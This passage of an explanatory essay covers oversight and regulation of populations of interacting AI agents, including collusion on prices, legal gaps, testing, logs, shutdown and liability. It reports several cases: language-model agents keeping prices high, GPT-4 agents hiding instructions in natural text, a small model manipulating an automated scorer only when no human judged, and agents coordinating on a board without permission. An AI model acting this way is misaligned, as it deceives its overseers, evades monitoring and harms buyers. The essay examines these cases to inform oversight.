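The ban helped with Grok but made things worse with GPT-5 Mini, whose average level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the average in all six pairings. They were used often, with 427 fines and 303 warnings, but only 12 suspensions.

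This is strong evidence that these agents respond to enforcement more than to a prohibition, but weaker evidence that buyers gained. The collusion score measures how unevenly each firm divides its output and how far one firm dominates each good, which the monitoring program also looked for. The score doesn't include prices. In Lin and colleagues' study, the firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That counts as severe collusion on this scale, yet it puts 85 units of each good on the market at a price of 57.5, which is lower than under competition. Total profits fell by 16 per cent under the penalties, but part of that drop was the fines themselves.

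The firms under penalties also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover. The main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the advice and the fines. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to satisfy a fixed measure without competing, and that a test with two firms is very narrow.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law in most countries doesn't forbid high prices as such. American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which still require some contact between firms. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that decides alone to adopt pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions. If two such programs then learn to punish each other's price cuts, the firms have normally committed no offence.

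The legal position is different when people use software to carry out an agreement. In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States after he and his competitors had agreed to coordinate their pricing programs. The use of programs made no legal difference because the sellers had agreed.

Whether competitors may use the same pricing software is disputed. By 2023, tenants in the United States had brought more than 20 lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, and the Justice Department sued the company in 2024. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict its use of competitors' confidential data. In a case about Las Vegas hotels, however, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that competitors don't restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned using a common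 pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone to follow such an algorithm's recommendations. Neither ban covers two separate programs that learned to keep prices high.

Some economists want the law to focus on the pricing rule instead of the agreement. An authority can obtain a program and test it in a simulated market, which it can't do with a manager's intentions. Calvano and colleagues suggest such tests for suspected cases, and Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could also test programs before firms use them. A program would fail the test if it responded to every price cut with a punishment.

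Such a test would be harder to apply to a language model, which has no pricing rule written in its code and can change its behaviour because of one sentence in a prompt. Firms can't use that as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The authority would also have to choose the right opponent for the test. The Q-learning programs that earned 85 per cent of the possible gain with a familiar rival at first earned only about 20 per cent with a new one, so a program tested against an unfamiliar rival could look much more competitive than it is.

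## What human oversight has to watch and control

Like pricing programs, many machines work as intended on their own and cause harm only when they interact, so an inspector who tests them one at a time might wrongly approve them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which two simulated drivers had to clear a two-lane road for an ambulance without consulting each other. One was a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on American traffic rules, under which drivers pull over to the right. The other was a copy trained on Indian conventions, which the paper takes to mean pulling over to the left. The American and Indian drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

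Each trained driver had learned its own rule and would probably have passed a test in the setting where it was trained. The models are old and the road was very simple, and anyone who had compared the two rules could have predicted the clash. But a procedure that approves one machine at a time doesn't make anyone responsible for comparing them.

Small faults can also add up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as "For Teenagers", and checked after each rewrite how many of ten factual questions a reader of the new version could answer. Accuracy fell gradually. Suppose each rewrite preserves 97 per cent of the facts, which an inspector might well accept. After 20 rewrites, only a little over half the facts would be left (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

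### Too many pairs, too little time

A population of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board without permission in July 2026 could form 719,400 pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about six working years. The same agents could form 287 million groups of three.

These figures are upper limits, because most of those agents never dealt with one another directly and the board gave investigators a single place to look. But an overseer doesn't know beforehand which pairs of agents will matter, and has little time to find out. In its first three hours, the board received a message about every nine seconds. At a minute each, one person working full time would need 29 weeks to review its 70,000 messages and files.

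Human overseers also have to understand the messages machines send each other. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other. When both kept learning from the exchange, their messages drifted away from human language. Nothing in the training rewarded them for staying intelligible. The researchers prevented the drift by letting only one program learn while the other kept imitating people.

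Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that without enough human text to anchor them, the models' behaviour will drift away from that of people. He supports this with a formal illustration, not measurements of deployed systems. He also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 agents hid instructions in natural-looking text, so a person may misunderstand a message that reads like ordinary English.

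### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as two drivers might. In *conflict*, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when sellers together keep prices high.

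A test called GovSim illustrates conflict. In it, language models shared a lake for fishing, a pasture for grazing or a limited capacity for industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. That was in 2024, and newer models may do better.

Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decline as agents get better at communicating, but the other two failures, conflict and collusion, may get worse because a more capable agent also pursues its own goal more effectively. The pricing experiments fit this view, since GPT-5.2 kept prices high just as GPT-4 had.

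Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. The examples in the table apply them to household devices.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another doesn't | A battery understates its charge to get a better price |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | Every charger on a street copies one mistaken note about the tariff |
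| Selection pressures | Training or customers favour harmful behaviour | Households keep the battery that earns most, which is the one that breaks its promises |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback | The charger and the battery switch on and off all afternoon |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make rigid ones | A battery refuses a useful loan because it can't rely on repayment |
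| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | The charger, the heat pump and the lights together can tell when a family is on holiday |
| Multi-agent security | Connections create new ways to attack | A hacked heat pump gives its neighbours false ratings |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap, and their list doesn't include estimates of how likely each one is. When they published it in February 2025, most of the risks had not yet appeared outside experiments. The list is most useful for deciding what to measure.

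### Harm that no operator intended

Campedelli, a criminologist, wants his field to study how machines interact. He divides harmful behaviour into three categories, each broader than the last. Criminal behaviour breaks criminal law, unlawful behaviour breaks any binding rule, and deviant behaviour departs from what people expect of a system, whether or not it breaks a rule.

Campedelli then distinguishes two ways a population of agents can come to do harm. Somebody may build the agents to cause harm, in which case investigators can look for a culprit. Or the harm may be "unplanned emergent deviance", which no designer or user wanted. For example, he imagines financial assistants that manage people's investments legitimately and, by learning from one another, discover a way to exploit a loophole or use their clients' money deceptively.

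Campedelli's strongest real-world case, the German petrol stations, is weaker than he suggests. He describes it as evidence that AI agents can violate laws without human intent. But if each station's program learned on its own to keep prices high, competition law normally doesn't treat that as an offence, so by his own definitions the behaviour was deviant but not unlawful. This matters for oversight because the police and the courts usually cannot act until a rule exists.

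Campedelli is more convincing about the difficulty of investigation. An investigator who wants to know why a group of agents did something faces what he calls "two-layered black boxes". The first layer is the inner workings of each model, and the second is the exchanges between models. An investigator who fully understood one model would still have to work out the second layer.

### Knowing whose agents they are

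Most safety research tries to change the agent itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks at tools outside the agent, and compares the two approaches to training drivers and installing traffic lights. The tools it covers attribute actions to someone, shape how agents deal with others, or repair damage afterwards.

Attribution starts with *identity binding*, verifying who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. An *agent ID* must then describe one running copy of the agent and not just the model, because two copies can have different users, tools and histories. The charger's ID might include its software, its certifier and its spending limit.

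The owner's name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, or confirm only that a real person owns the agent. This protects the household's privacy from its neighbours, but the intermediary then has a list of who runs which agent.

Identifying agents helps after something has gone wrong, and it makes it harder for one person to pose as many. But it shows little about what a group of agents is doing. A register would have listed every agent on the July board under one company, and two batteries that keep prices high can both be properly registered. An agent's past record may also be a poor guide to what runs under the same name tomorrow, because its operator can replace it. Törnberg therefore wants records of which model each agent runs on as well as who operates it.

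IDs also depend on other parties recognising them. Chan and colleagues contrast them with tools that help even if few others adopt them, such as an oversight layer that lets a user step in before an agent acts.

### Logs, and who reads them

A message log lets an investigator reconstruct who told whom what, and when. Investigators don't have to read the whole log to find a problem. If 70 of 70,000 messages reveal one, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 70. Recognising such a message is harder, because a reader may not understand a message such as "ready when you are" without the twenty before it.

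Machines can affect each other without exchanging messages. Two pricing programs can respond to each other's price cuts by lowering their own prices, and a heater and an air conditioner in the same room affect each other by changing its temperature. Overseers of such machines need records of prices, temperatures and loads, along with any reasons the machines record for their actions.

Logs also cost privacy. Messages between a heat pump and a charger show when a family sleeps, goes to work and comes home.

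Campedelli suggests that machines could do some of the watching, as security software already does with viruses. "Policing agents" would monitor other machines and intervene when a risk passed a set threshold. He concedes that abnormal behaviour is hard to define in systems nobody fully understands, and that these agents could themselves become a means of surveillance.

Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on texts that mentioned that language models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews for another model to score out of 10. In about 4 per cent of cases, it manipulated the scorer into giving 1,000. It never tried this when told that a person would do the scoring. Both models were weak by current standards, but the result is a reason to test an automated monitor against the agents it will watch before relying on it.

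Investigators also need to hear about incidents. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build protocols that make their agents more useful, because customers pay for those, but too few protocols for reporting incidents. They see this as a reason for governments to fund some of the reporting protocols.

### Testing the whole population

Testing machines together is the direct response to harms that appear only when they interact, but it is difficult to choose which combinations to test. If ten companies each make a home battery, and each battery must also work with others of its own kind, there are 55 pairings. If every company releases a monthly update, all on different days, each update requires testers to repeat ten pairings, for a total of 100 tests a month. Larger mixed groups add many more combinations.

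Developers may also be reluctant to give rivals an unreleased product. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could use their AI safety institutes, for instance, to help developers coordinate.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a population that fails 7 per cent of the time would still get through 40 trials without a failure about once in twenty attempts. The population's size and how its members were connected also affected the outcome of the word-choosing experiments, so a test with 20 batteries in a ring is not enough to justify approving 20,000 on an open network.

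A useful test would vary the number of agents, their connections and the mix of models, and would run long enough to replace some of the agents. It should also include a version in which the agents can't observe one another, to show whether interaction causes any harm that appears. If the harm remains in that version, the fault lies in the individual machine, and the maker can look for it there.

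Testers still have to guess what agents will encounter once they are deployed. Hammond and colleagues therefore want studies of how well simulations match real deployments, which would require operators to share records from both.

### Limits on connection and spending

Operators can limit which agents communicate without understanding how the agents work. If an operator divides 1,200 agents into 60 separate groups of 20, only 11,400 possible pairs remain, or 1.6 per cent of the original number, and a fault that starts in one group can reach at most 19 other agents. This works only if the groups are actually separate. OpenAI meant the July agents to work alone, but they did not.

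Separating machines also removes much of the reason for connecting them. Twenty houses on one street get sunshine at the same time, so if they can trade electricity only with each other, their batteries fill up together and no house needs to buy.

Chan and colleagues describe a milder measure, the *agent channel*, which separates agents' traffic from other traffic on the same service. An electricity supplier could slow or close that channel during an emergency while customers kept using the ordinary website.

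A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit what the whole population spends, as with the ten thousand agents that all order heat-pump filters at once. A shared limit applies to the total. The Olympic Peninsula market suggests that this can be done, since it almost always kept imported power under its ceiling. Whoever runs the cable or the market has to enforce the ceiling, because no single household can see the total.

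### Stopping and starting again

Shutdown is simplest when there is only one machine. In a population, each owner can shut down one machine, and perhaps nobody can shut down all of them. Stopping one machine may also change little if another takes over its task.

Stopping everything is also risky. After a town's water heaters have been without power for several hours, nearly all the tanks are cold, and the heaters can all start together when power returns, as they would at the start of a cheap tariff. An operator who can stop a population of machines therefore also needs a plan for restarting it in stages. Trading halts have a similar weakness when many markets stop together.

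Stopping the agents doesn't remove what they wrote. Some July agents adopted another group's way of signing messages, although that group had stopped before they arrived. If an institution survives the replacement of its members, switching them off doesn't end it. Human overseers also have to find the notes, scores and rules the agents left and decide what later agents may read.

Chan and colleagues describe *rollbacks*, which undo actions an agent has already taken. A shop can refund a heat-pump filter, but no one can undo a night without heating. Rollbacks are most useful when people decide in advance which actions must be reversible before an agent may take them.

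### How much variety is enough

If every charger runs the same software, one fault affects them all. *Human-machine social systems* asks regulators to govern the "ecological diversity" of people and machines, and variety of this kind can at least be measured. One formula, which economists also use to describe how concentrated a market is, gives the effective number of systems:

N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

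where each p is one system's share of the population. Five systems with equal shares give N = 5. If one of the five has 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, N is only 1.5. For the July agents, of which about 95 per cent ran on a single model, it was about 1.1. The calculation should count underlying models, since five brands may all rent the same one. Hammond and colleagues recommend "ecosystem graphs", maps of which products depend on which data and models, and these could supply the shares.

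More variety isn't always better. In the ambulance test, the two identical drivers hardly ever clashed, while the different ones usually did. *Human-machine social systems* reports similarly mixed results for groups that include people. Well-connected bots that acted with a little randomness helped people coordinate faster on hard problems. But in a game about forming groups, bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups.

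The best compromise may be to standardise the few rules that machines have to agree on, such as which way to pull over, and let makers differ on everything else. That wouldn't stop collusion, because programs that differ from each other have also learned to keep prices high.

### Which conditions people can withdraw

Machine interaction depends to varying degrees on mutual dependence, memory, shared meaning and human recognition. An overseer could try to remove any of them.

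| Condition | How people could withdraw it | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Give each device a fixed share of the power | With 3 of the cable's 9 kilowatts each, the 7-kilowatt charger never runs at full power |
| Memory | Clear the agents' histories after each deal | A battery can't refuse one that failed to repay it |
| Shared meaning | Allow only a fixed list of messages | The agents can't make agreements that the list's authors didn't foresee |
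| Human recognition | Refuse to treat the machines' agreements as binding | Honest buyers and sellers lose their protection too |

The strongest evidence is for controlling agents' memory. Without a record of partners' choices, no group of agents in the labelling game reached agreement. But clearing the record would destroy information an investigator needs. An operator can avoid this by keeping a copy that auditors can read but the agents can't.

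Mutual dependence is the hardest to remove. People can cut the messages between devices, but devices on the same cable still affect one another's supply, and sellers in the same market still see one another's prices. A fixed list of messages doesn't prevent this either, although it works where every exchange has to pass through one program, as in AMELI's auction.

Owners, companies or courts can withdraw recognition without engineers. The machines then lose whatever they gained from having people honour their deals, but they may keep dealing with one another, as the two forgotten batteries did.

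Disconnecting devices that coordinate with one another becomes harder once the power system depends on them. A household can disconnect its charger and pay a slightly higher bill. But a utility that put off building a new line because its customers' devices shared power so well may be unable to disconnect them in January without causing blackouts. To keep that option, the utility has to pay for spare capacity even in years when it isn't needed.

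### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or help keep the electricity supply safe. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them with a button or similar control. An ordinary home charger would probably not count as high-risk.

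The article covers one system and the people who watch it. Even if every battery on a street had an attentive owner and a working stop button, the article would not require anyone to monitor how the batteries behave together.

It also doesn't apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products under EU safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on readiness, but the final text has fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

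The EU's Data Act comes closer to regulating what happens between machines. Article 36 covers smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) used to share data. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the requirements, which include access controls, an archive of transactions and code, and a safe way to stop or interrupt the contract. Whoever sells the application or deploys the contract for others must meet these requirements.

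The Commission has proposed deleting Article 36. It argues that key terms are unclear and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) would keep the article, because deleting it would remove minimum safeguards from automated data sharing. The Commission is right about the conflict with blockchains, but such a rule matters most for contracts that nobody can stop. According to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated tracker of legislation, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating on 7 October 2026. Article 36 remains law until they change it.

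Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, decide where a person must give approval, and test agents together as well as individually. It therefore partly covers populations of agents, but mainly those run by a single organisation, which remains responsible for what its agents do.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering security, identity and how agents from different makers can work together. Such standards could make connections between agents safer, but they are voluntary, and they do not make anyone responsible for a whole population of agents or determine who pays for damage.

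### Who pays for the damage

Suppose a thousand heaters follow the same cheap tariff and their combined load destroys a transformer, even though no heater was faulty and no owner was careless. Hammond and colleagues identify two difficulties in such a case. First, a court often has to find that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and there is little case law on what users and developers should expect of AI agents. Second, if several parties are responsible, the court has to divide liability for the damage among them.

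An existing doctrine, joint and several liability, partly solves the second difficulty. It lets the victim claim the whole sum from any one responsible party, who can then seek contributions from the others. That is reasonable when the agents of three companies caused a loss together, but it would be harsh to make one household out of a thousand cover the whole loss. In this case, the company that set the tariff was probably best placed to foresee the problem.

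The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the damage. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A manufacturer might therefore be liable for a charger that is safe alone but dangerous when connected to a common make of battery. But the rules compensate individuals, for harms such as injury and damage to private property. They would not compensate the utility for its transformer, or customers for the high prices that two programs had learned to maintain.
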